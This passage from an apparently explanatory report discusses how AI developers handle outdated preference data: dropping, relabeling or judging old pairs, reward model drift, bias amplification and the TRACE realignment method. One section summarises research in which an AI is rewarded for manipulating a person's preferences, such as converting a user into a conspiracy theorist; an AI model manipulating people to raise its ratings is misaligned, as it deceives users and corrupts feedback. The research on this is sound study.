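A company that no longer has its old pairs may still have the reward models it trained on them. Wolf and colleagues tried combining the reward models from all rounds by averaging their scores, averaging their parameters, or taking the lowest score. With 70-million-parameter models, none of these methods clearly beat using the newest reward model on its own. With 160-million-parameter models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest did almost as well by the fourth round as training on all the data. Combining reward models only makes sense if the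 old ones learned a standard that the company still wants.

### Why reward models keep old pairs and DPO drops them

Meta mostly left older batches out of the DPO step for Llama 3 in 2024, but it trained each round's reward model on all the preference data it had collected. This makes sense because DPO and reward modeling use the stored answers differently.

A reward model only has to rank answers, so it can learn from bad answers and from answers the current assistant would never write. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends using answers from several models in reward model data, because preferences between very similar answers carry little information.

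DPO's loss depends on the relative gain in a stored answer's probability, however rare the answer was to begin with. Suppose the assistant would write an old preferred answer once in a billion attempts. Raising this to two in a billion lowers the loss as much as raising another preferred answer from one in ten to two in ten, but no user would notice the change. Some of what the model learns carries over to similar answers, but much of the training goes into text that the assistant doesn't produce.

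More recent reports mostly fit this pattern. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Raters chose the more engaging of two replies, and Meta trained each new reward model on all the batches to date. The table shows how often four of these reward models picked the raters' preferred reply in each batch, for conversations that raters read rather than took part in.

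| Reward model trained on data up to | Batch of 23 September 2024 | Batch of 18 October | Batch of 18 November | Batch of 29 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Each reward model did little better than guessing on the next batch, even though that batch came only about a month later. After the model trained on the new batch, its accuracy there rose to over 70%, and its accuracy on older batches barely fell. Nie and colleagues attribute the lack of conflict between batches to a decision to keep the rating guidelines almost constant. They didn't train a reward model without the early batches, so the results show that keeping old pairs did no harm, but not how much it helped.

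The same team used DPO only for small, urgent fixes to safety and style. Its main training method was reinforcement learning, in which the assistant writes new answers as it trains, so only the prompts can be old. Even so, in a test on real users, a model trained on prompts from conversations with the latest version got 10.6% deeper engagement than one trained on prompts from earlier versions, evidently because people talk differently to a better model.

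Other developers keep the prompts and replace the answers. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes how a Japanese project had each LLM-jp-4 model write four answers to every prompt. An LLM judge scored the answers from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, and the team built a DPO pair only if the best answer scored above 6 and beat the worst by at least 2 points.

A new batch of preference data may not improve on the old one if the two answers in each pair are too similar in quality. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the team rebuilt the preference data from the previous version, OLMo 2, using better models to write the answers, and saw no improvement over the old data. The team suspected that both answers in each pair were now too good for the preference to teach anything. New pairs with a clearer contrast did significantly better than the old data.

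There is less evidence on moving preference data from one model to another. Lambert wrote in Interconnects in 2024 that his former team at Hugging Face had tried to train one model on preferences collected for another, and failed. The attempt involved a single small paid contract, and he gave no figures. It could have failed because of the mismatch between models, the amount of data or its quality. Still, a company that buys or inherits another developer's archive should test it on a small reward model first.

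### What remains after a batch is gone

Leaving batch 1 out of the next training run doesn't undo its effect on earlier runs. The current assistant may have been built from a checkpoint trained on batch 1. A reward model fitted to batch 1 may have selected example answers for later fine-tuning, as Meta's reward models do for its AI characters. If the company also used that reward model to label new pairs, some recent labels still follow the old refusal rule.

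Wolf and colleagues' experiments show how persistent the effects of earlier training can be. They compared restarting the assistant from the original checkpoint in each round with continuing from the previous round's assistant. Restarting was the most reliable method. The assistant that continued became overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, and its average score from the 7-billion-parameter model didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth round. A third method, which started each round from a blend of the previous round's starting point and result, improved steadily but didn't catch up with restarting, and it couldn't fix the runs that had gone furthest wrong.

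Those runs failed because of overoptimisation, not outdated labels, so the experiment doesn't measure how long a refusal habit would last. It does show that better data in later rounds may not repair an assistant that has already gone wrong. Restarting also discards whatever useful things the assistant learned in between.

To remove a batch's influence as fully as possible, a company has to start from a checkpoint that predates it, train a new reward model without it, and replace any labels or example answers that the old reward model produced. Researchers have also developed "machine unlearning" methods intended to erase particular data from a trained model. Luccioni and colleagues warn that people tend to underestimate the influence of individual data points and overestimate how much later fine-tuning changes a model. They cite work showing that outsiders can sometimes recover details of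 deleted data even after a model has been retrained without it.

### Biases that new batches bring in

Dropping old batches makes the training data more up to date but more dependent on the current assistant's answers. If those answers have a systematic fault, training on the new preference pairs can reinforce it. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) deliberately built such a case. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write two kinds of answers to prompts containing "can you": good answers that mentioned "AI", whether or not it was relevant, and poor answers that didn't.

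The researchers then had the model write four answers to each of 5,120 prompts. GPT-4.1 ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst formed a preference pair. Only the preferred answer mentioned AI in 41% of pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.12%. GPT-4.1 showed no preference for the word itself, and a survey of human raters gave a similar result. The labels couldn't record that raters had chosen the answer for its quality. Training on these pairs, either with DPO or through a reward model, raised the share of answers mentioning AI from 19% to nearly 100%.

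A fault in one model's preference data can also pass to another model through a reward model. Hahm and colleagues trained new reward models on the same pairs and used them to train two models without the original fault. The share of answers mentioning AI rose from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other.

Collecting new batches slowed the growth of the bias, but only after several rounds. The researchers ran five rounds, each time adding pairs written by the best model so far and restarting the assistant from its original checkpoint. The bias grew as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first, more slowly in the fourth, and much less in the fifth. By then both answers in most of the new pairs mentioned AI, so choosing between them no longer rewarded mentioning it. But the quality of the answers also improved more slowly in the fifth round.

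Nobody has shown that this happens in ordinary training, and the researchers leave the question open. When they made the biased and unbiased answers about equally good, the bias didn't grow. The effect therefore requires a fault that tends to appear in better answers. That is plausible for some faults, such as excessive length or emoji, but less so for others.

Their test of mixed data is the most relevant to old batches. They added biased pairs to a widely used Anthropic dataset, making up 0%, 3% or 5% of the total, and the bias spread at 5%. If 500 pairs in batch 4 of the invented archive had such a fault, they would make up 5% of the training data if the company used only that batch, but 0.5% if it used the whole archive. Old pairs written by other models may therefore dilute a fault specific to the current model, but not one it inherited from its predecessors.

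A company can also look for such faults in each new batch. Nie and colleagues compare preferred and rejected answers on features such as length and the frequency of emoji and stock phrases. A large difference is a warning sign, but the check only covers features that someone thought to measure.

### Dropping batch 1 from the invented archive

The table compares four choices for the archive, using the earlier estimate of 1,760 reversed medical pairs and assuming that no other preferences have reversed.

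| Training data | Pairs left | Medical pairs | Safety pairs | Reversed pairs left | Unreversed pairs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four batches | 100,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 1,760 | 0 |
| All except batch 1's medical pairs | 96,000 | 6,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 2,240 |
| Batches 2 to 4 | 60,000 | 6,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 38,240 |
| Batch 4 only | 10,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 0 | 88,240 |

Dropping all of batch 1 removes about 22 unreversed pairs for every reversed one, while dropping only its medical pairs removes 1.3 for every reversed one. If the true share of reversed pairs among the medical pairs is nearer 24% than 44%, the second figure rises to about 3, which is still far below 22.

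The 1,760 reversed pairs are under 2% of the archive, but they have a large effect on medical questions. Suppose they are the pairs in batch 1 that compare a refusal with careful help, and 44% of the medical pairs in later batches make the same comparison. The archive then has 4,400 such pairs. If raters depart from the majority 14.6% of the time, as estimated earlier, 57% of the labels favour careful help, and a reward model trained on them would predict that raters prefer it at that rate. Without batch 1's medical pairs, the prediction rises to 85%, the true rate at which individual raters would choose careful help.

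Dropping the rest of batch 1 would bring no comparable benefit, and the most harmful loss would be in the safety data. The archive has only 5,000 safety pairs. Batch 1 contains 2,000 of them, and relabeling found no sign of reversal in those. A type of safety request that appears once in every 200 pairs would be left with 15 examples instead of 25.

For the reward model, the company should therefore exclude only the 4,000 medical pairs. Correcting the reversed labels instead may work even better, depending on how well the company can identify them. If it also trains with DPO, it should use mainly batch 4, perhaps adding the 1,000 safety pairs from batch 3.

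The 500 medical pairs that current raters judged twice can then become a test set, provided that neither the new reward model nor its starting checkpoint has trained on them. Both new raters would contradict the old label on about 173 pairs, and roughly four out of five of those would be real reversals. If the new reward model often agrees with the old labels on these pairs, the refusal rule is probably still influencing it through another source, such as labels that an earlier reward model produced.

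## Having current raters label old pairs again

Excluding batch 1's medical pairs from training would remove about 1,760 preferences that have reversed, but also 2,240 that still hold. Relabeling keeps every prompt and answer and replaces only the judgment. It takes rater time and assumes that today's raters are a better authority than the original raters. That assumption is easier to defend when a guideline has changed than when only tastes have.

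### The procedure

The company first uses the blind sample from each stratum to decide which kinds of pair to relabel. In the invented archive, only batch 1's medical pairs showed a clear change. It helps to treat pairs that compare a refusal with an answer as a separate group.

Each rater then sees the prompt, the two answers in random order, and the guideline with its version number, but not the old label. Showing the old label could sway the rater and probably wouldn't save time, judging by an experiment in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025). In it, 410 crowdworkers tagged excerpts from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy, some unaided and others with tags suggested by a language model. In the main dataset, unaided workers took 54 seconds per item and the others 66 to 91, though an extra question about the suggestions accounts for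 some of the difference. Workers who saw suggestions felt more confident, and they adopted so many of the suggestions that the overall mix of labels changed significantly.

Three raters vote on each pair without seeing one another's votes. The form should also let them mark both answers as unacceptable, so that DPO doesn't train the model to imitate the better of two bad answers.

These marks are hard to compare across years because people become stricter even when the answers stay the same. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. They used only votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on models whose versions never changed. When the same two models were compared, the share of voters choosing "both are bad" rose by 1.7 percentage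 points a month. In the 14 pairings with many votes in both 2023 and 2024, that share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Individual voters became stricter over time, so changes in who was voting can't explain the whole rise.

Chen and colleagues removed most of this trend from one model's results by subtracting the monthly changes in other models' results, which cut the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A company can do something similar by including the same few hundred reference pairs in every labeling job and comparing the share marked "unacceptable" among the other pairs with the share among the reference pairs.

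Raters' standards can also change during a single job. *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (2014) describes how people's idea of a category shifts as they label, which makes their early and late labels inconsistent. One precaution is to treat the first few hundred pairs as practice, settle the unclear cases in the guideline, and then relabel those pairs.

The new votes go beside the old label and don't overwrite it. For the question about doubling blood pressure tablets, the record might contain one vote for the refusal under the old guideline, then one vote for the refusal and two for the careful answer under the new one. The company can compute a training label from these votes and recompute it later if it changes its mind about which votes should count.

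### What a new label can and can't repair

Relabeling can correct for label changes from any source. If the guideline changed, raters apply the new one. If two labeling companies judged differently, relabeling with one of them makes the archive consistent, but it also spreads that company's habits to every pair. If people's views changed, the new labels reflect what raters think now.

Relabeling can't correct input change, as the pair about why the sky is blue illustrates. A new label on a question nobody asks any more is accurate but useless. Relabeling all 90,000 pairs whose answers come from earlier models would add no comparisons between answers the current assistant would write.

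The company can also have the current model write two new answers to the old prompt and ask raters to judge those. This takes as many votes as relabeling and deals with both kinds of change. But if the current assistant rarely refuses medical questions, it will usually write two careful answers, and the reward model will get few examples of a careful answer beating a refusal. It makes sense to relabel pairs that contain one refusal and one answer, and to write new answers for prompts where both old answers were refusals.

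### What the votes buy

In the invented archive, each rater disagrees with the majority label 14.6% of the time, so a new vote on a pair whose preference hasn't reversed is wrong as often as the old one. Replacing every label in batch 1's general stratum with a single new vote would take 34,000 votes and leave about 5,000 wrong labels, as many as before.

Several votes do better. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, a study of repeated labeling by unreliable workers, give the error of a majority vote for any odd number of voters. With three voters, the majority is wrong when two or all three of them are:

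$$E_3 = 3e^2(1-e) + e^3$$

For *e* = 14.6% this comes to 5.8%. Five votes bring it down to 2.5%. The formula assumes that raters make their errors independently.

The medical stratum starts with a much higher share of wrong labels. The preference has reversed on 44% of pairs since they were first labeled. The old raters mostly followed the earlier preference, so 85.4% of the labels on those pairs are wrong by the current standard. On the other pairs, 14.6% of the labels are wrong through ordinary error. In total, 46% of the 4,000 labels are wrong.

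| New votes on each of batch 1's 4,000 medical pairs | Total votes | Wrong labels | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,830 | 46% |
| One | 4,000 | 586 | 15% |
| Two, and a third if they disagree | 9,000 | 232 | 6% |
| Three | 12,000 | 232 | 6% |
| Five | 20,000 | 100 | 2.5% |

Asking for a third vote only when the first two differ gives the same majority label as always asking for three, because a third vote can't overturn two that agree. The first two raters disagree on a quarter of pairs, so this saves 3,000 votes.

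Relabeling all of batch 1 with three votes per pair would take 120,000 votes. The medical pairs would take 12,000 of those votes and end up with about 1,600 fewer wrong labels, or one for every 7.5 votes. The other 36,000 pairs would take 108,000 votes and end up with about 3,200 fewer, or one for every 34 votes. The errors in these non-medical pairs are unrelated to the age of the labels, and batch 4 has them at the same rate. At 50 cents a vote, relabeling the medical pairs would cost $6,000 and relabeling the whole batch would cost $60,000. Raters will probably charge more to read long medical answers.

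The first new vote on a pair gives most of the benefit, and it may be enough for training a reward model, because random errors shrink the gap between two answers' scores but don't reverse it. A test set needs more care, since every wrong label in it counts against a model that was right. The 500 medical pairs set aside for testing already have two current votes each, so about 125 tie-breaking votes would complete them.

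The company should train on the individual votes rather than the majority label. On pairs that compare a refusal with careful help, about 85% of single votes favor careful help, which gives a score gap of 1.76 under the Bradley-Terry formula. Majority-of-three labels favor it 94% of the time, which gives a gap of 2.79. If batch 1 had majority labels and the other batches had single votes, the gap would depend on the mix of label types. Giving each of the three votes a weight of one third avoids this, and the consistent scale is a bigger benefit here than better accuracy. Sheng and colleagues found that weighting votes this way often beat majority labels when raters were right only 60% of the time, but gave no advantage at 80%.

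### Relabeling only the pairs that look wrong

Relabeling only the pairs whose old label favors a refusal introduces a bias, though it could save a company money, since those are the labels that conflict with the new guideline. Suppose 1,000 medical pairs in batch 1 each compare a refusal with an answer. Under the new guideline, most raters would prefer the answer in 800 of them and the refusal in the other 200, such as when the user asks how much of a drug would be fatal. The old raters were told to prefer refusals and chose them about 854 times.

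| | Relabel only the pairs labeled for refusal | Relabel all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes, at three per pair | 2,561 | 3,000 |
| Wrong labels where the answer is better (800 pairs) | 40 (5%) | 46 (6%) |
| Wrong labels where the refusal is better (200 pairs) | 39 (20%) | 12 (6%) |

The difference comes from 29 pairs in which an old rater chose the dangerous answer by mistake. Those labels look right under a guideline that favors answering, so nobody checks them again. The company saves 15% of the votes, but the reward model is trained on data in which the dangerous answer wins in a fifth of the cases where it should lose. To avoid this, the company should choose which pairs to relabel by their content, before anyone looks at the labels.

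Sheng and colleagues found a similar problem with a method that sends extra votes to the items whose existing votes are most divided. It did well at first but later did worse than giving every item the same number of votes. Most of the extra votes went to a small set of items that kept drawing mixed votes, and the method never returned to items whose few votes agreed on the wrong answer. If raters are right 60% of the time, three unanimous votes are wrong 23% of the time. At the archive's error rate, they would be wrong only 0.5% of the time, so selecting by old label is the more serious danger for this company.

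### Choosing pairs on a limited budget

A company that can't afford to relabel every affected pair needs a way to rank them. Sheng and colleagues combined two signals: how unsettled an item's existing votes are, and how unsure a group of models trained on the data is about the item. On the first signal, a 2–1 vote scores 0.31 and a 3–0 vote scores 0.06. In tests on 12 datasets, with simulated workers who were right 60% of the time, models averaged 73.7% accuracy when all items were relabeled equally. Selecting items by votes gave 76.4%, by model uncertainty 78.8%, and by both 79.5%. An old archive with one vote per pair has no divided votes, so at first the company can rank pairs only by the models' predictions.

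The money for relabeling could instead go to labeling new pairs. Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014), in *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*, compared getting another vote on an old item with getting a first vote on a new one. In their simulations, relabeling helped most when the model was flexible enough to memorize errors, when workers were moderately accurate, and when the budget was small. With workers who were right 75% of the time, relabeling did better up to a budget of about 60,000 labels, and single labels on more items did better beyond that. With very accurate workers, single labels were always better. *Re-Active Learning* (2016), by the same researchers, presents methods that make this choice item by item.

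Based on these findings, a reward model's extreme flexibility favors relabeling preference data, but a large budget and raters who are right 85% of the time favor new pairs. The simulations used small classifiers and random errors. But an outdated guideline produces errors that all go in the same direction, so the first new vote on a reversed pair is worth more than these results suggest. After that vote, the company is in roughly the situation that Lin and colleagues studied, and further money is probably better spent on new medical pairs.

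A more recent method uses a reward model to find the labels that people should correct. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF* (short for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback), start by having a language model label every pair. They train a reward model on these labels and compute, for each pair, the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's score. A large positive gap means the reward model agrees with the label, and a negative gap means it doesn't. Then they sort the pairs by this gap:

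- Near the top, they trust the language model's labels and keep them.
- At the very bottom, they reverse the labels automatically.
- People label pairs from the edge of that bottom group, where errors are common but the right answer is less obvious.

The next reward model trains on the trusted pairs and the human labels, with each human label repeated four times so that the far more numerous machine labels don't outweigh them. Pairs in the uncertain middle stay out at first and return gradually. Each round, people label 4% of a random quarter of the dataset, or 1% of the whole.

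On Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless answers, GPT-4o's labels matched the reference labels 74.7% of the time. After people had labeled 6% of the data, the new reward model matched them 89.6% of the time. On a dataset of summaries, agreement rose from 78.8% to 88.0% after people had labeled 7%. Having people label the same number of randomly chosen pairs brought only marginal improvements. When Xu and colleagues trained an assistant with DPO on the first dataset, a judge model preferred its answers to the starting model's 58.1% of the time, compared with 55.7% when all the labels came from the reference set. The selection method and the repetition both mattered. With a weaker labeling model, five rounds of human labels without the repetition and the cautious choice of pairs raised accuracy only from 75.0% to 75.8%, while the full method reached 87.7%.

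These experiments used no new raters. The "human" labels were the datasets' original ones, but the researchers had first trained a reward model on them and reversed every label that didn't match its predictions, 25% in one dataset and 20% in the other. This probably made the labels easier for another reward model to predict, so a company should expect smaller gains with real raters.

When the method is applied to an old archive, the results also depend on which data the reward model is trained on. A model trained on batch 1 alone learns to score refusals higher, so the outdated labels end up among those that best match its scores. A model trained on all four batches scores careful help only 0.28 points above a refusal on pairs that compare the two, so the outdated labels are hard to tell from ordinary close calls. Training on batches 2 to 4 widens the gap to 1.76 points, and the outdated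 labels fall towards the bottom of the ranking, where people will check them.

Xu and colleagues guard against a badly wrong starting point by asking people to check under 0.1% of pairs, taken from the top of the ranking. For batch 1 that would be at most 40 pairs, perhaps four of them medical, which is too few to reveal a problem confined to one stratum. A company should use some of its votes, say a fifth, to label pairs drawn at random from each stratum. It can use those votes to estimate how many wrong labels the ranking missed.

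### When the current judgment should win

The case for preferring the current judgment to the old one is strongest when someone can name what changed. An old label that favors a response recommending a drug that has since been withdrawn is wrong, whatever the old raters thought. If the company has rewritten its guideline, it is responsible for how the assistant behaves under the new one. Relabeling doesn't imply that the old raters made a mistake, since they may have followed their instructions perfectly.

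The case for relabeling is weaker when the only reason is that people's views may have changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* argues that an AI system should follow legitimate changes, such as those that come from reflection, but not arbitrary ones caused by fatigue or inattention. For ordinary comparisons, preferences may not have changed much. Chen and colleagues found that voters had become harder to satisfy, but the stronger of two unchanged models kept winning the same share of decisive votes throughout 2024. That share is an average over many prompts, so changes in opposite directions could have canceled out. Still, it suggests that relabeling general questions because they are old would mostly reproduce the old preferences.

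A harder problem arises if using AI has changed the raters. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to order fast food. They model such cases as a sequence of steps in which the AI's actions can change the person's preferences as well as the world. This leaves open which version of the person should evaluate each step.

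Judging an AI's actions by the preferences a person holds at each moment can reward manipulation. In another example, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He rates the first step at −100 but, once converted, rates every further step at +100, so influencing him becomes worthwhile at the third step. Using only his final preferences makes manipulation worthwhile even sooner, because his initial objection no longer counts. Using only his initial preferences removes the incentive to convert him, but if Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the AI will keep him one, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind.

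Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is so cautious that it often prevents the AI from acting. Training on an unrevised archive resembles the rule that uses initial preferences, and relabeling moves towards using later ones. Relabeling every year may not help, because people whose preferences an AI has already shaped may confirm them.

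The analysis concerns an AI that deals with one person over many steps, while a paid rater compares two answers under a written guideline. It shows that a training method can reward influence, not that current raters have been influenced. The evidence that AI use changes what people want comes mostly from other settings:

- In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants used an AI every day for a month. The share who would choose a person to talk to about a personal matter fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. Among those assigned to discuss personal topics, it fell from 82.6% to 72.3%.
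- *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found the opposite pattern for AI that tries to build a relationship with the user. People liked it at first, but its appeal faded over a month, so short-term ratings overestimated their long-term approval.
- In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), people rated manipulative AI agents about as highly as neutral ones for soundness and informativeness.

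These results don't show whether old or current labels are more trustworthy. Someone who has used a very warm assistant for a month may judge it more accurately than a newcomer, but someone who has come to rely on it may judge it less accurately. The manipulation study implies that asking raters whether an AI has influenced them won't answer this question. A company can have heavy and infrequent users of its assistant label the same sample. If the two groups disagree, exposure may be the cause, but heavy users could also have had different tastes to begin with.

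Working conditions may also affect how raters label. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that the longer raters are exposed to distressing material, the more they will prefer answers that validate the user unconditionally. Nobody has confirmed this, but a company can check it by comparing how often each rater picks the more validating answer early and late in the relabeling job.

*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues against training AI on whatever users reward in the moment. It answers the objection that companies need products people enjoy by arguing that the harms of such training, including AI that flatters its users, could eventually create pressure for change. That is a prediction about politics and markets, and it gives a company no method for labeling a pair.

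In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose a test called reflective endorsement, based on whether people, looking back, would stand by what happened or prefer a readily available alternative. To apply this to an archive, the company could wait until the blind votes are in, then show raters a sample of pairs whose labels were reversed, with the reasons for each label, and ask which label they would defend. It could ask again a few weeks later. People often fail to notice when someone has swapped their recorded choices, so raters should write down their own reasons before seeing anyone else's.

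This test relies on the person's final preferences, so someone whom an AI has persuaded will endorse the persuasion. Kanwal and Tran partly address this weakness with a second rule, which limits how far and how fast a system may move people's preferences compared with a baseline. They leave open what the baseline is, how to measure the movement, and how much to allow, and they describe these as normative choices. A company might use people who rarely talk to the assistant as its baseline.

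The most cautious rule Carroll and colleagues consider would accept only behavior that every version of the person prefers to having no AI. A company could approximate this rule by training only on pairs where the old label and the new majority agree. In batch 1's medical stratum, this would discard 46% of the pairs, including most of those the new guideline was meant to change. This filter makes more sense for questions that no guideline settles, where dropping a disputed pair loses little.

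Relabeling can also remove the views of former raters. If the first labeling company's raters came from more countries or age groups than the second's, replacing their 70,000 labels would unintentionally narrow the range of people the assistant learns from.

For matters of taste, the company can count the old label as one vote alongside the new ones. In the earlier example, the share of raters preferring the longer answer fell from 55% to 45%. If each group gets half the votes, the reward model learns that length makes no difference on average, which describes the two groups together better than either group's majority preference does. For medical refusals, the company should store the old vote but leave it out of training, because it records an instruction the company has withdrawn.

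## Relabeling old pairs with a model and a written guideline

Three human votes on each of batch 1's medical pairs would cost about $6,000, and the company would have to pay again the next time the guideline changed. It could instead have a language model, called an LLM judge, judge the pairs using the current guideline. The model can work through 4,000 pairs in an afternoon, and it judges the last pair under the same instructions as the first. But its mistakes tend to fall on the same kinds of question every time, while the mistakes of separate raters partly cancel out.

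### Checking both answers

The simplest method is to reverse the label on every pair whose preferred answer breaks the new guideline. Suppose that in one of batch 1's medical pairs, the user asks whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, a blood thinner. The preferred answer declines to discuss medication, and the rejected one says the two are fine together. The new guideline calls for careful help, so the refusal is no longer acceptable. But reversing the label would train the assistant to recommend a combination that can cause serious bleeding. The old raters recorded only that the reassuring answer was worse than the refusal, and it is still a bad answer.

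Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues (2025), in *The Realignment Problem*, call this error the false dichotomy problem. Their method, TRACE (Triage and Re-align by Alignment Conflict Evaluation), avoids it by having GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, check the two answers separately. The model receives the prompt, one answer and the new guideline, and marks the answer as compliant or not. The two marks determine what happens to the pair. The table applies this method to four medical pairs from the invented archive, all labeled under the old rule of preferring refusals.

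| User's question | Old preferred answer | Old rejected answer | Under the new guideline | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should I double my blood pressure tablets after missing a dose? | Declines | Explains the risk and suggests calling a pharmacist | Only the rejected answer complies | Invert |
| Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin? | Declines | Replies that it is fine | Neither complies | Punish both |
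| How many painkillers would be fatal? | Declines and gives a crisis line | Gives a number | Only the preferred answer complies | Retain |
| What helps with a mild cold? | Suggests rest, and a doctor if it gets worse | Gives the same advice and explains which remedies work | Both comply | Retain |

The last row shows how a yes/no check can miss a change in preference. Raters who had to favor refusals chose the answer closest to a refusal, but current raters would probably prefer the fuller answer. Both answers comply, so the check leaves the pair unchanged. In the slides for their 2026 talk at ICML, a machine learning conference, Sen Sharma and colleagues treat such a pair as having no new preference signal.

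This rule is reasonable when a guideline settles whether to refuse, as one probably does for most of the reversed medical pairs in batch 1. It would be useless for the archive's 34,000 general pairs, because nearly all of those answers break no rule and the check would keep almost every pair, however much tastes had changed. The judge has to compare the two answers with each other to detect a change in taste.

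### Training on the sorted pairs

TRACE updates the assistant without a reward model. It starts from the assistant trained under the old guideline, keeps a frozen copy as the reference, and applies a different loss to each group of pairs.

Inverted pairs get the DPO loss with the two answers swapped. That loss depends only on the gap between the answers, so it can't deal with two bad answers. If training made both of them ten times less likely, the loss would stay the same. For each answer in a punished pair, TRACE therefore uses a loss from a method called negative preference optimization:

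$$-\log \sigma\left(-\beta \log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right)$$

The symbols mean the same as in the DPO loss, and $y$ is the answer being punished. The loss starts at 0.69 and falls as the answer becomes less likely. The downward push also weakens. With $\beta = 1$, its strength drops from 0.5 at the start to 0.09 once the answer is a tenth as likely as before. A push that never weakened could keep damaging the model long after the bad answer had become rare.

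Suppressing two answers doesn't teach the assistant what to write instead. As an optional step, TRACE has a model write a compliant answer and trains the assistant to prefer it to the previously preferred answer. For the warfarin question, the new answer would warn about bleeding and suggest asking a pharmacist before taking ibuprofen. No person checked these model-written answers in the 2025 experiments. A company should have a clinician read at least a sample before using them on medical questions.

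TRACE penalizes the assistant for moving its probabilities on the preferred answers in retained pairs away from those of the frozen copy. The penalty is a KL divergence. Wolf and colleagues also used a KL divergence to track how far training had moved their assistant.

TRACE also gives some conflicting pairs more weight than others. It first builds a small target batch (100 pairs in the published code) that represents the desired behavior. About a third are retained pairs, a third are inverted pairs in their new order, and the rest compare a bad answer from a punished pair with a compliant answer. TRACE then calculates the gradient of the loss on this batch, which is how much a small change in each model parameter would change the loss.

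TRACE scores each conflicting pair by multiplying its gradient by the target gradient, number by number, and adding up the results. Suppose a model has only two parameters and the target gradient is (2, 1). A pair with gradient (1, 1) scores 2 + 1 = 3, a pair with (1, −1) scores 2 − 1 = 1, and a pair with (−1, 0) scores −2. The current version sets negative scores to zero and divides the others by their total, so the three weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Training on the first pair moves the model most strongly in the desired direction, while training on the third would move it the wrong way.

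The final loss adds everything together:

$$\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{conflicts}} w_i L_i \;+\; \alpha \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{retained}} \text{KL}_j$$

Here $w_i$ is a conflicting pair's weight, $L_i$ is its inverting or punishing loss, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the anchor. The 2025 version weighted only the punished pairs.

The weights rely on two shortcuts. Accounting for how the loss curves in each direction would be more exact but is impractical for billions of parameters, so Sen Sharma and colleagues assume the same curvature in every direction. For punished pairs, they also draw the target batch's compliant answers at random from the whole dataset, so the target for the warfarin question could be a good answer about an unrelated topic.

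A more serious weakness is that GPT-4o's marks determine both the conflicts and the target batch. Weighting can reduce the effect of scattered errors but not consistent ones. If GPT-4o misreads one clause of the guideline the same way every time, the misread pairs will agree with the target and may receive high weights.

### How well TRACE worked

The main experiment used up to 20,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of safety comparisons that covers 19 kinds of harm. The researchers wrote a new guideline that ranks these harms by seriousness, allows some sensitive content in educational or therapeutic contexts, and requires answers to acknowledge uncertainty. In one example, the old model refuses to help a user who describes severe anxiety. The updated model suggests breathing exercises and talking to friends, and recommends seeing a professional if the anxiety persists.

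*The Realignment Problem* (Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues, 2026) compares TRACE with plain DPO on pairs that GPT-4o had relabeled. Its main measure is guideline agreement, the share of the assistant's answers that comply with the new guideline.

| Model | Pairs | Plain DPO on relabeled pairs | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5,000 | 35.9% | 55.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10,000 | 46.5% | 65.5% |
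| Llama-3.1-8B | 20,000 | 52.2% | 70.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5,000 | 37.1% | 54.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10,000 | 48.2% | 66.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 20,000 | 53.9% | 71.8% |

TRACE did better with 5,000 pairs than plain DPO did with 20,000, but the comparison may have put DPO at a disadvantage. According to the notes to the published code, *TRACE* (2026), the relabeling step keeps pairs in which both answers violate the guideline, and the files for the DPO runs contain only a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. So plain DPO apparently learned to prefer one violating answer to another. A fairer baseline would have left those pairs out.

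The same notes report that a "DPO-Gold" model reached 73.8% in a test of noisy labels, compared with 70.2% for TRACE. They don't explain how DPO-Gold differs from the plain DPO model, which scored 52.2%. With 20% of the sorting labels deliberately flipped, DPO-Gold fell to 62.4% and TRACE to 61.5%. It is therefore uncertain how much TRACE gains over ordinary retraining on relabeled data.

The researchers removed parts of TRACE one at a time from the Llama model trained on 20,000 pairs to see which parts mattered. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, and the attacks are prompts designed to trick the model into breaking the guideline.

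| Version | Guideline agreement | MMLU score | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
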